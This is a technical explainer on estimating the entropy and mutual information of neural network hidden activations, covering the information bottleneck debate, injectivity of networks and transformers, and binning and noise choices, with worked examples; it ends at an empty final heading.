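# Estimating the entropy of a neural network's hidden activations, and what the estimate says about computation

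## Entropy, mutual information and hidden activations

The entropy of a neural network's hidden activations measures, in bits, how much the network's internal state varies from one input to the next. Researchers use estimates of it to compare layers, to follow a network through training, and to argue about why trained networks work on inputs they were not trained on. The definitions come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. They are simple for variables with countable values, such as letters or coin flips, but activations are real numbers, which causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

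### Hidden layers

A feedforward neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for that function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In symbols, with X for the input,

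T₁ = σ(A₁X + b₁), T₂ = σ(A₂T₁ + b₂), and so on,

where A is a matrix of weights, b a vector of constants and σ the nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The vector T that a hidden layer produces for one input is its hidden activation, and for a layer of d units it is a point in d-dimensional space.

Once training has fixed the weights, an ordinary network always gives the same activation T for the same input. T is a random variable only because the input is drawn at random. A layer's entropy is therefore relative to a distribution of inputs, and changing that distribution can change the entropy even if the network stays the same.

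The case for measuring layers in bits is that individual units have little in common across networks. Two networks that start from different random weights can solve the same task with units that respond to quite different features. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed treating the whole layer as one variable and measuring its mutual information with the input and with the correct answer. Neither quantity changes when an invertible function recodes the layer, so in principle researchers can compare a layer of 10 units with a layer of 3, or one architecture with another.

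### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X with countable values is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values and p(x) is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Take four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Then H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. This is also the average number of yes-no questions that a good questioner needs, asking about the likeliest outcome first. If the four outcomes were equally likely the entropy would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most that four outcomes allow.

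Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so renaming the outcomes doesn't change it. Merging outcomes can only lower it. For example, if the last two of the four outcomes become indistinguishable, H drops from 1.75 to 1.5 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(T|X), is the uncertainty about T that remains on average once X is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

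I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X).

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;T) equals both H(T) − H(T|X) and H(X) − H(X|T). It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and T is a copy of X that noise flips 11% of the time. T has 1 bit of entropy, and about half a bit of uncertainty about T remains once X is known, so I(X;T) is about 0.5 bits. It would be 1 bit with no noise, and 0 if noise flipped the copy half the time.

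For a deterministic layer with countable values, the input determines the activation, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T). This is why papers on the subject often use "the entropy of the layer" and "the information the layer has about the input" interchangeably. Adding noise to the activations makes the two quantities differ.

### Differential entropy

For a variable with a probability density, Shannon put an integral in place of the sum. The result, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), is what textbooks now call differential entropy:

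h(T) = −∫ p(t) log₂ p(t) dt.

Differential entropy, h, resembles the entropy of a discrete variable, but it can be negative, so it isn't a count of the bits needed to identify an outcome. A uniform variable on an interval of width w has density 1/w, which gives h = log₂ w. This is 0 bits at width 1 and −1 bit at width 1/2. A Gaussian variable with standard deviation s has h = log₂(s√(2πe)), which is about 2.05 bits for s = 1 and negative for any s below about 0.24.

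The explanation in Shannon's paper is that the measurement is relative to a coordinate system. The zero point is a uniform distribution over one unit of volume, and anything more confined than that comes out negative. Changing the unit moves the zero. Multiplying a one-dimensional variable by a gives

h(aT) = h(T) + log₂|a|,

and in d dimensions the added term is d log₂|a|. (For a general invertible matrix A it is log₂|det A|.) A length in millimetres thus has about 10 bits more differential entropy than the same length in metres.

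A layer's differential entropy can change without changing the network's predictions. If a layer has 10 units whose activations have a joint density, doubling its outputs and halving the weights the next layer applies to them raises the layer's differential entropy by 10 bits but leaves every prediction the same.

Cutting the line into small cells shows what h leaves out. If each cell has width Δ and one records only which cell the variable falls in, the result has countable values and an ordinary entropy, roughly

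H(cell) ≈ h(T) − log₂ Δ

when Δ is small. For the uniform variable on an interval of width 1/2 and cells of width 1/1024, there are 512 equally likely cells and H = 9 bits, which is −1 + 10. Halving the cells adds another bit, and so does every further halving, without limit. In a 10-dimensional layer with a density each halving adds about 10 bits. The ordinary entropy of a continuous variable is therefore infinite, and h is what remains after subtracting the part that depends only on the fineness of the ruler.

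Differences between two differential entropies do have a fixed meaning, because a change of unit shifts both terms equally. Mutual information is such a difference:

I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X).

Let X be Gaussian with variance 3, and let T be X plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Then T has variance 4, and h(T) is about 3.05 bits. The conditional entropy h(T|X) is the entropy of the noise, about 2.05 bits, so I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) = 1 bit. Multiplying T by 10 raises the two entropies to about 6.37 and 5.37 bits, but their difference is still 1 bit. Applying invertible functions f and g to the variables, including nonlinear ones, also leaves the mutual information unchanged: I(X;T) = I(f(X);g(T)).

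### The data processing inequality

Processing a signal cannot increase what the signal reveals about its source. Formally, if Z depends on X only through Y, so that the three form a chain X → Y → Z, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

For example, suppose the noisy copy of the coin flip passes through a second stage that also reverses it 11% of the time. Together, the two stages reverse about 20% of flips, and the information about the original flip falls from 0.5 bits to about 0.29. If the second stage had instead swapped heads and tails every time, no information would have been lost, because an invertible step preserves mutual information. An invertible step can change differential entropy, however, as multiplication by 2 does.

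The layers of a feedforward network form a chain of this kind. Write Y from now on for the correct label. The network sees the label only by way of the input, and each layer sees the input only by way of the layer before, so

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

These orderings hold for the true values, but estimates can violate them. If a table shows a deep layer with more information about the input than the layer feeding it, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

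### The information bottleneck

Interest in measuring layers this way grew out of a proposal by Naftali Tishby. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace it to 1999, when Tishby and colleagues posed the problem of finding a representation T of an input X that discards as much of X as possible while keeping what matters for predicting Y. One version minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where a larger β puts more weight on prediction. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep networks, suggesting that each hidden layer should approach a solution to this problem. To observe this, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted every layer at successive moments of training as a point with coordinates I(X;T) and I(T;Y). They reported a short phase in which information about the label rose, followed by a long one in which information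 about the input fell. They called the second phase compression and believed it was largely why the networks did not overfit, but other researchers soon disputed this interpretation.

### The network with 4,096 inputs

The network behind those plots is tiny, and much of the later argument concerns it or close relatives. It takes 12 inputs, each of which can have two values. That makes 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby made equally likely, so H(X) is exactly 12 bits. After the input come layers of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, the last of them the output. The units use tanh, except in the final layer, which uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. (The paper is not quite consistent about widths: its text counts a 12-unit layer among the hidden ones, and one of its plots comes from a network with widths 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1.)

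The task has two classes. The 12 inputs stand for 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, and the rule for the label ignores rotations of the sphere. Patterns that a rotation turns into one another form a group, and the 4,096 patterns fall into 64 such groups. To produce labels, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby computed a number f(x) for each pattern, compared it with a threshold θ, and softened the cut:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(f(x) − θ))).

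They chose θ so that the two classes were about equally common, and γ large enough that the pattern almost determined the label. The mutual information I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1. For their main plots, they trained 50 copies of the network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps on small batches of examples. Each copy started from different random weights and was trained on a random 85% of the patterns.

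The input has 12 bits and the label needs at most 1, so a layer has room to discard information. A layer that recorded only which of the 64 groups a pattern belongs to would have at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits about the input, and would lose nothing about the label. Unlike with real data, every possible input is available with its exact probability, so a researcher can run all 4,096 patterns through the network without worrying about inputs missing from the sample. The researcher must still decide how to treat the continuous activations.

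Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged a drawback of this invariance. For a deterministic rule, shuffling the 4,096 patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged, even when it turns a simple rule into a patternless one. Mutual information alone therefore cannot distinguish a rule that is easy to learn from one that a network could only memorise. Their remedy was to add noise. A softened label like the one above varies with a pattern's distance from the boundary between the classes. This restores some information about the geometry, but it depends on someone's choice of how soft to make the label.

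### Entropy of the next-token distribution

Work on language models often reports a different entropy for each layer, calculated from the probabilities assigned to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, obtained such probabilities at every layer by passing the layer's activation directly to the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. They interpreted a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as a widening of the set of candidate tokens, and a fall as a narrowing. In four models from the Llama and Gemma families, the change in entropy had a rank correlation of between 0.74 and 0.88 with the change in the number of leading candidates.

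Next-token entropy is computed for one activation at a time. It measures the spread of a distribution over a finite vocabulary, so the formula for H applies directly, without dividing the activation space into cells. The entropy of the activations, H(T), measures their spread across inputs, so it is not defined for a single activation. One entropy can be high while the other is low. Suppose 1,000 equally likely prompts produce 1,000 different activations, each leading to a near-certain next token. The next-token entropy is close to zero for every prompt, while H(T) is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If a layer instead sent all the prompts to the same activation, and that activation decoded to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, the next-token entropy would be at its maximum and H(T) would be zero.

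## Choosing a quantity that is finite and can change

The natural quantity to estimate when measuring a layer in bits is I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and the hidden activation. In an ordinary network, the input fully determines the activation, so the true value of I(X;T) is usually either infinite or a constant that depends only on the inputs. Neither value helps in comparing layers or following training. Researchers therefore estimate a modified quantity, and the meaning of the estimate depends on the modification.

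### Continuous inputs

A single tanh unit with one input X, uniform between 0 and 1, outputs T = tanh(X). If we divide the range of T into cells of width Δ and record only which cell T falls in, X determines the cell. The mutual information between X and the cell therefore equals the cell's entropy, roughly h(T) − log₂ Δ bits, which grows without limit as the cells shrink. The cell is a function of T, so by the data processing inequality I(X;T) is at least this large for every Δ, and is therefore infinite. In terms of differential entropy, T has no spread for a given X, so h(T|X) = −∞ and h(T) − h(T|X) is infinite.

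Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is infinite for whole layers with almost every choice of weights. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of all weights. The theorem requires at least part of the input's distribution to have a density. The activation function must either be smooth with a strictly positive slope, as tanh and the sigmoid are, or change distances only by bounded factors, as leaky ReLU does by multiplying negative numbers by a small positive constant. The layer itself doesn't need a density, so the theorem also covers layers with more units than the input has dimensions, which can't have one.

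An estimator applied to a finite sample still returns a finite number. Amjad and Geiger argue that this number reflects the estimator and the data set more than the mutual information.

### Finitely many inputs

Suppose instead that the input takes N distinct, equally likely values, so that H(X) = log N. Then I(X;T) = H(T), which is at most log N and equals log N exactly when the map from inputs to activations is injective, meaning that no two inputs share an activation.

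With a strictly increasing activation function, collisions almost never happen. A first-layer unit with weights a gives two inputs x and x′ the same output only if a·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a plane through the origin of weight space. A plane has no volume, so random weights from any distribution with a density have probability 0 of lying on it. The 4,096 patterns of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network form 8,386,560 pairs, and the planes for all these pairs together still have no volume. The first layer therefore maps the patterns to 4,096 different points, and the same argument applies to each later layer in turn.

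Unless training puts the weights exactly in one of these sets, I(X;T) in that network is 12 bits, or ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats, in every hidden layer throughout training. An injective layer also preserves all the information the input contains about the label, so I(T;Y) stays at about 0.99 bits. In exact arithmetic, all the points in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plots would coincide.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) recomputed the curves for this network with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached a flat line at 8.3 nats. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the published rises and falls could not be changes in I(X;T). Amjad and Geiger reached the same view of training on any finite data set, where I(X;T) is a piecewise constant function of the weights and can change only when two examples start or stop producing the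 same activations. They point to an experiment by Saxe and colleagues in which I(X;T) stayed at the logarithm of the data set's size throughout training.

### ReLU units and narrow layers

ReLU, a very common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero. If two inputs make all of a layer's weighted sums negative, both produce the zero vector. A small enough change in the weights leaves those sums negative, so the weights that cause such collisions fill a positive volume of weight space. If a quarter of the 4,096 patterns produced the zero vector and the rest produced distinct activations, H(T) would be 3/4 × 12 + 1/4 × 2 = 9.5 bits, and no later layer could recover the 2.5 bits lost.

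ReLU can also make the mutual information finite for a continuous input. Amjad and Geiger give an example in which two ReLU units combine into a ramp,

f(x) = ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − b),

which is 0 below a, climbs to b, and stays there. Suppose half the inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 the climb falls in the gap, the output takes two values, and I(X;T) is 1 bit. Moving a to 0.1 puts part of the climb inside the lower interval, and I(X;T) becomes infinite. So although the quantity can change in a ReLU network, its jumps say little about how the layer treats most inputs.

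In exact arithmetic, the argument for injectivity also applies to narrow layers. Even a single tanh unit can give 4,096 patterns 4,096 different outputs. Goldfeld and colleagues note that a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations even when deeper layers have fewer units. But 4,096 values between −1 and 1 lie less than 0.0005 apart on average, and much closer if the unit is near its limits. On a real machine, rounding can therefore make a narrow, saturated layer merge inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, tanh comes out as exactly 1 for any argument above about 9.

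### Language models

Several parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, map some different vectors to the same or nearly the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so it gives almost the same output for a vector and for its double. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore distinguishes between arbitrary inputs, for which transformers cannot be inverted, and a restricted set of inputs, for which they can. Text is a restricted input because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite list.

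Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer that reads text from left to right gives different prompts different final-layer activations at the last token, with probability 1. Their assumptions are:

- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
- activations of at least four numbers, and at least one attention head in every block (attention is the step that brings information from earlier tokens into later positions);
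- components that are real-analytic, meaning locally equal to a convergent power series, as tanh and the common activation function GELU are and ReLU is not;
- random starting weights from a distribution with a density;
- a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. To rule out the first case, they construct one set of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the start) are enough. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. There are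 finitely many prompts, so the collision set, which contains all weights that give any two prompts the same activations, also has no volume, and random weights almost surely fall outside it. They still do after training, because a gradient step is a locally invertible map of weight space, except on a set without volume, and therefore can't move a set of weights with positive volume into the collision set.

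Someone can still cause collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The conditions on training are a bigger limitation. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the analysis to each layer separately and listed common practices it does not cover, including gradient clipping and low-precision weight updates. The case for injectivity in models trained in practice therefore rests partly on tests.

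Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token activations of all pairs, about 5 billion, in several models. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. They again found no collisions, in what they report as more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also recovered prompts from the activations at every position of one layer, using an algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the computed activation matches. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error. Exact recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method for future work.

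Therefore, 100,000 different, equally likely prompts give a last-token H(T) of log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, in any layer without collisions. (The embedding layer can have collisions because its last position holds no information about earlier tokens.) But the distances between activations vary from layer to layer. In Phi-4-mini-instruct, the smallest distance between two prompts grew from 0.014 in the first layer to about 9 in the last. Von Strauss found similar growth with depth in Llama and Qwen models, but most of it disappeared once he corrected for the larger size of later activations.

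### Binning and noise in the measurement

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby valued mutual information for its invariance under invertible recoding, but the same invariance keeps it constant during training when the network is injective. A quantity that changes during training has to depend on the distances between activations, and it then usually depends on their scale too, as differential entropy does.

The most common modification is to bin the activations. Because the input determines which cell the activations fall in, I(X;Bin(T)) equals H(Bin(T)), which measures how many cells the activations occupy and how evenly they fill them. The bin width sets how far apart two activations must be to count as different. Amjad and Geiger caution against treating the result as an approximation to I(X;T), which has no finite value for continuous inputs. They suggest choosing bins for the property one wants to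 detect, using different bins for the input and label terms if necessary. Binning doesn't guarantee that the quantity will change. Goldfeld and colleagues divided each unit's range into only two bins in a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits, and H(Bin(T)) still stayed near its maximum for 10,000 images, ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats, in all layers throughout training.

Adding noise during the measurement is a smoother alternative. The researcher runs the network normally, adds Gaussian noise Z to the recorded activations, and estimates

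I(X;T + Z) = h(T + Z) − h(Z).

This quantity is how much an observer could learn about the input by reading the layer's activations T with an instrument of limited precision. The network itself is more precise, because the next layer receives T without the noise. Suppose a first layer gives two equally likely inputs activations 0.001 apart, and the noise scale is 0.01. The observer learns only about 0.002 bits about which input it was. If the next layer multiplies the difference by 1,000, its activations are 1 apart, and an observer with the same instrument learns the full bit.

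Information appears to increase from one layer to the next, although the data processing inequality forbids this for the true values. This happens without any estimation error, because the second noisy measurement isn't computed from the first and the inequality therefore doesn't apply to the pair. The same can happen with binned activations, because the next layer computes with T, not with the bin that T falls in. An increase between layers is therefore a sign of estimation error only when the inequality applies to the quantity being estimated.

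### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues instead put the noise into the network's own computation. In their noisy network each hidden layer produces

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ,

where f_ℓ is the ordinary layer and Z_ℓ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation β, the noise scale, added independently to every unit. The output layer has no noise. Each layer now receives the noisy activation of the one before, so the layers form a true chain and the data processing inequality holds. In the example of the two activations 0.001 apart, the second layer would multiply the noise by 1,000 as well, and its activation would carry no more than the original 0.002 bits.

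The noise also makes the mutual information finite. A tanh unit's value before noise lies between −1 and 1, so the variance of each unit in T is at most 1 + β². For any given input, the noise leaves each unit with a variance of at least β². The difference between the entropies of Gaussians with these two variances gives an upper bound of (d/2) log₂(1 + 1/β²) bits for a layer of d units. For one unit, the bound is 3.3 bits at β = 0.1 and 1.2 bits at β = 0.5.

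Goldfeld and colleagues show what the number means with a single noisy neuron, T = tanh(wX + b) + Z. It has four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class, and the noise scale is 0.01. Training starts from w = 0 and makes w grow, with b close to −2.3w. The outputs before noise are then easy to calculate:

| w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | I(X;T) in bits |
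|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 4 | about 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | about 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 2 | about 0.8 |

At first the four inputs spread out. Then those of the first class approach the lower limit of tanh, one after another, until the gaps between them are small compared with the noise. I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of inputs, or groups of inputs, that remain distinguishable at the noise scale. It is somewhat lower when the groups are unequal. In the last row, the two groups have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits instead of the 1 bit for two equal groups.

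The noise scale affects the direction of the trend as well as its size. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the noise large enough, it blurred the three inputs of the first class together at every value of w. I(X;T) then only rose as the two classes moved apart, so the same neuron in the same training run shows compression at one noise scale and none at another. An estimate for a noisy network needs its β stated alongside it. (In larger networks, too, Goldfeld and colleagues traced falls in I(X;T) to activations drawing together, which a later section takes up.)

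A noisy network is informative about ordinary networks only if the two are alike. To check this, Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, at several noise scales. They also trained one version with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. They counted errors on the validation set and averaged over eight random starts:

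| Network | Validation errors (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| β = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| β = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| β = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |
| Dropout | 39 ± 3.9 |

Up to β = 0.1 the noise made practically no difference to the error count. The activations were also similar in direction to those of the noise-free network when β was small, and less similar as β grew. However, Goldfeld and colleagues switched the noise off at test time, so the error counts show only that training with noise does little harm. The mutual information describes the network with the noise on, and the error counts don't measure how well that network performs.

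They recommend choosing the β that gives the best performance on held-out data, as one would choose the strength of dropout. In practice they sometimes raised β further, because their estimator, described in a later section, needs more samples when the noise is small. In those cases, the choice of β depended partly on how much computation was available.

### The network's own number format

A computer stores each activation with a limited number of digits, so T already has finitely many possible values and an ordinary discrete entropy. The researcher does not need to add bins or noise. As long as later layers compute with the rounded values, the data processing inequality holds, and H(T) depends on which inputs the machine maps to different activations.

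At the usual precision this gives the same constant again, because collisions are so rare. The entropy changes only when the rounding is coarse. Von Strauss rounded the activations of trained language models to 8 bits per number and found no collisions among his sampled prompts. At 4 bits he found a few, mostly in deeper layers, and attributed them to the rounding itself. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in 4-bit and 8-bit models, but they rounded the weights, so their tests don't show whether rounding the activations causes collisions. The option is more useful for small networks that compute with few-bit numbers, which the next section discusses. A single 8-bit unit can carry at most 8 bits, less than the 12 bits of the 4,096 patterns.

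### Coarser labels

A researcher can also leave the activation T unchanged and measure its mutual information with something simpler than the whole input. This can be a label C with few values, such as the digit in an image or the current token in a text. Then I(C;T) can't exceed H(C), even if T is continuous. For ten equally common digits, H(C) is 3.32 bits.

The mutual information I(C;T) between the label C and a layer's activations T is finite, but it doesn't change if T identifies the input and the input determines the label. T then identifies the label too, so I(C;T) equals H(C) in every such layer, even in an untrained network. In a related result, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2019) showed in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that when the input determines the class, different layers of a classifier that makes few errors cannot show a strict trade-off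 between compression and prediction.

Coarser labels are therefore most useful together with bins or noise. With bins,

I(C;Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T)) − H(Bin(T)|C).

The first term is the spread of all activations over the cells, and the second is the average spread among activations with the same label. Suppose the labels are tokens, and a layer's binned activations have 10 bits of entropy overall and an average of 7 bits among activations for the same token. Then 3 bits distinguish one token from another, and the other 7 reflect differences in context.

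Amjad and Geiger consider coarsening the activation instead, by replacing it with the network's predicted class. The information about the input is then at most the logarithm of the number of classes, and the result depends on how easily the label can be read from the activation. In one of their examples, two networks each have a single output that carries the full bit about a two-valued label. One network puts the two classes on opposite sides of 0.5, and the other interleaves them. Thresholding the outputs at 0.5 preserves the full bit in the first network and leaves no information about the label in the second.

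## Choosing the bins

The binned entropy H(Bin(T)) depends on the bins as well as on the layer. Narrower bins give a larger value, and moving the bin edges can change whether the value falls or rises during training. Much of the dispute over whether neural networks compress their inputs comes from researchers binning the activations in different ways.

### Rényi's relation

The first section gave the approximate relation between bin width and entropy without proof. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi published it in 1959, and the derivation is short. Let T be a single variable with a continuous density p, and divide the line into cells of width Δ. Each cell contains a point tᵢ where the density equals its average over the cell, so the probability of the cell is p(tᵢ)Δ. The entropy of the cell index is then

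H(Bin(T)) = −Σ p(tᵢ)Δ log₂(p(tᵢ)Δ)

= −Σ p(tᵢ) log₂ p(tᵢ) Δ − log₂ Δ × Σ p(tᵢ)Δ.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the last term is simply −log₂ Δ. The term before it is a sum over narrow strips that approaches the integral for differential entropy as the cells shrink. For small Δ, therefore,

H(Bin(T)) ≈ h(T) − log₂ Δ.

In d dimensions the cells are cubes with volume Δᵈ, and the same steps give

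H(Bin(T)) ≈ h(T) − d log₂ Δ.

Halving the width adds about one bit per dimension, so a binned entropy without its bin width has no meaning.

The relation is accurate only when the cells are small compared with the features of the density. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, cells of width 1 with an edge at zero give 2.10 bits, close to the predicted 2.05. For cells of width 4, the predicted value is 0.05 bits, but the true value is 1 bit if an edge lies at zero and 0.31 bits if a cell is centred there. With coarse cells, the entropy depends on the position of the edges as well as their spacing.

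The relation also holds only if the activations have a density. If a layer with 1,000 units depends smoothly on 12 continuous inputs, its activations lie on a surface of at most 12 dimensions and so have no density. Halving the bin width then adds at most about 12 bits to the entropy, rather than 1,000. With finitely many inputs, the entropy stops growing once every activation has its own cell, which is why the curves that Goldfeld and colleagues computed for the network with 4,096 inputs flatten towards 8.3 nats, or 12 bits, as the bins shrink.

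### A worked example

Suppose a layer of two units gives four equally likely inputs the activations (0.1, 0.2), (0.35, 0.45), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.9). Square cells with an edge on each axis give these entropies:

| Activations | Cell width | Groups of inputs that share a cell | H(Bin(T)) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| Original | 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
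| Rotated clockwise by 45° | 0.5 | 1, 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

The four activations are distinct in every row, so H(T) is always 2 bits. Adjusting the next layer's weights could undo the rescaling or the rotation and leave the network's predictions unchanged.

Rotating the activations can change the binned entropy because the cells are boxes aligned with the units. For activations with a density, this effect fades as the cells shrink, since rotation doesn't change h(T). Rescaling does change h(T), so it shifts the binned entropy by the same amount at any small cell width.

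The same problem arises when a researcher adds noise for the measurement instead of binning. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* with a linear network that has one hidden unit and computes w₂w₁X. Dividing w₁ by c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged. But if X is a standard Gaussian and the assumed noise has variance σ², the information in the hidden unit is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²/(c²σ²)) bits. For w₁ = 3 and σ = 1, this is 1.66 bits with c = 1 and 0.5 bits with c = 3.

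### Equal-width bins

Equal-width bins have the same resolution everywhere, so two activations a given distance apart are about equally likely to share a bin wherever they lie. They suit tanh units because their outputs have a natural range, from −1 to 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 bins, each 1/15 wide.

A layer of d units with m bins per unit has mᵈ cells, so its binned entropy can't exceed d log₂ m. With 30 bins, even a 3-unit layer has 27,000 cells, enough in principle to put each of the 4,096 patterns in its own cell. If the entropy of such a layer is well below 12 bits, the activations must be concentrated in a small part of the available space.

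ReLU units have no upper limit, so the researcher has to choose the range. Saxe and colleagues trained the network first, found the smallest and largest activation over all units and epochs (passes through the training data), and divided that interval into 100 equal bins. They point out that this gives the same result as an infinite row of bins of that width, because no activation falls outside the interval.

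Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, object that when the bins span the activations of all layers and epochs, the estimate for one layer depends on other layers and on later training. They found that the largest activations differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. Suppose a layer's activations reach 1 early in training and 100 at the end, and 100 bins cover the range from 0 to 100. Early on, every activation falls in the first bin and the estimate is zero. If training only multiplies the activations by 100, the estimate rises by several bits. A longer training run that produced larger activations would widen the bins, which could change the earlier estimates too.

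Refitting the range for each layer and epoch removes this dependence on scale, but then a single large activation can set the bin width. If one activation grows tenfold while the others stay the same, the others end up in about a tenth of the bins and the entropy falls. A fixed range is better for determining what an instrument of fixed precision could distinguish. Refitting makes more sense when the next layer's weights can compensate for scale and the question is whether the pattern of activations has changed.

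### Equal-occupancy bins

Chelombiev and colleagues preferred bins that each contain the same number of distinct activation values. For every layer and epoch, they pooled the values from all the layer's units, removed repeats, and set the bin edges to divide the remaining values equally. They then replaced each unit's activation with its bin number and computed the entropy of the resulting vectors. This procedure does not require choosing a range, works the same way for every activation function, and places more bins where the activations are dense.

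However, it discards most of the information about distances. The single neuron from the previous section, with inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and now without noise, shows what this does to an estimate:

| w | Outputs | 30 equal-width bins on [−1, 1], bits | 4 equal-occupancy bins, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
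| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

As the first three outputs get closer together, the entropy falls with equal-width bins but stays at 2 bits with equal-occupancy bins, because the outputs are still different numbers in 64-bit arithmetic and each gets its own bin. For any single unit with distinct values, m equal-occupancy bins give an entropy of about log₂ m, whatever the values are.

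With equal-occupancy bins, the entropy of a layer with several units can still fall if values coincide exactly, or if one unit's values bunch together relative to the other units' values and end up in the same bin. But this fall is evidence of a different change from a fall with equal-width bins. Multiplying all activations by a constant, or applying the same increasing function to all of them, doesn't change the equal-occupancy result as long as distinct values stay distinct.

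### Two-way splits

The coarsest useful scheme divides each unit's values into two groups. Hintze and Adami (2023) used it in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* to find which of 20 hidden units carried information about the digit in an image through to the network's output. In earlier work they had split each unit's values at the median, which puts half in each group and so treats every unit as having the maximum entropy of 1 bit. They came to consider that assumption inappropriate for most units.

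They therefore switched to k-means clustering with two clusters, which looks for two centres and assigns each value to the nearer one. Suppose a unit produces values near −1 for 90% of the images and near 1 for the other 10%. K-means separates these groups and gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A median split divides the large group, perhaps on tiny differences, and puts 40% of the images in the same bin as the 10% near 1. This gives 1 bit, but most of that entropy is unrelated to the unit's two distinct states.

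K-means divides a unit's values into two groups even if they form a single continuous hump. Both splits also adapt to each unit, so neither reflects how large the unit's activations are. Even with only two bins per unit, twenty units give 2²⁰ cells, about a million, while MNIST has only 70,000 images. The next section covers the errors this causes.

### Clusters of whole activation vectors

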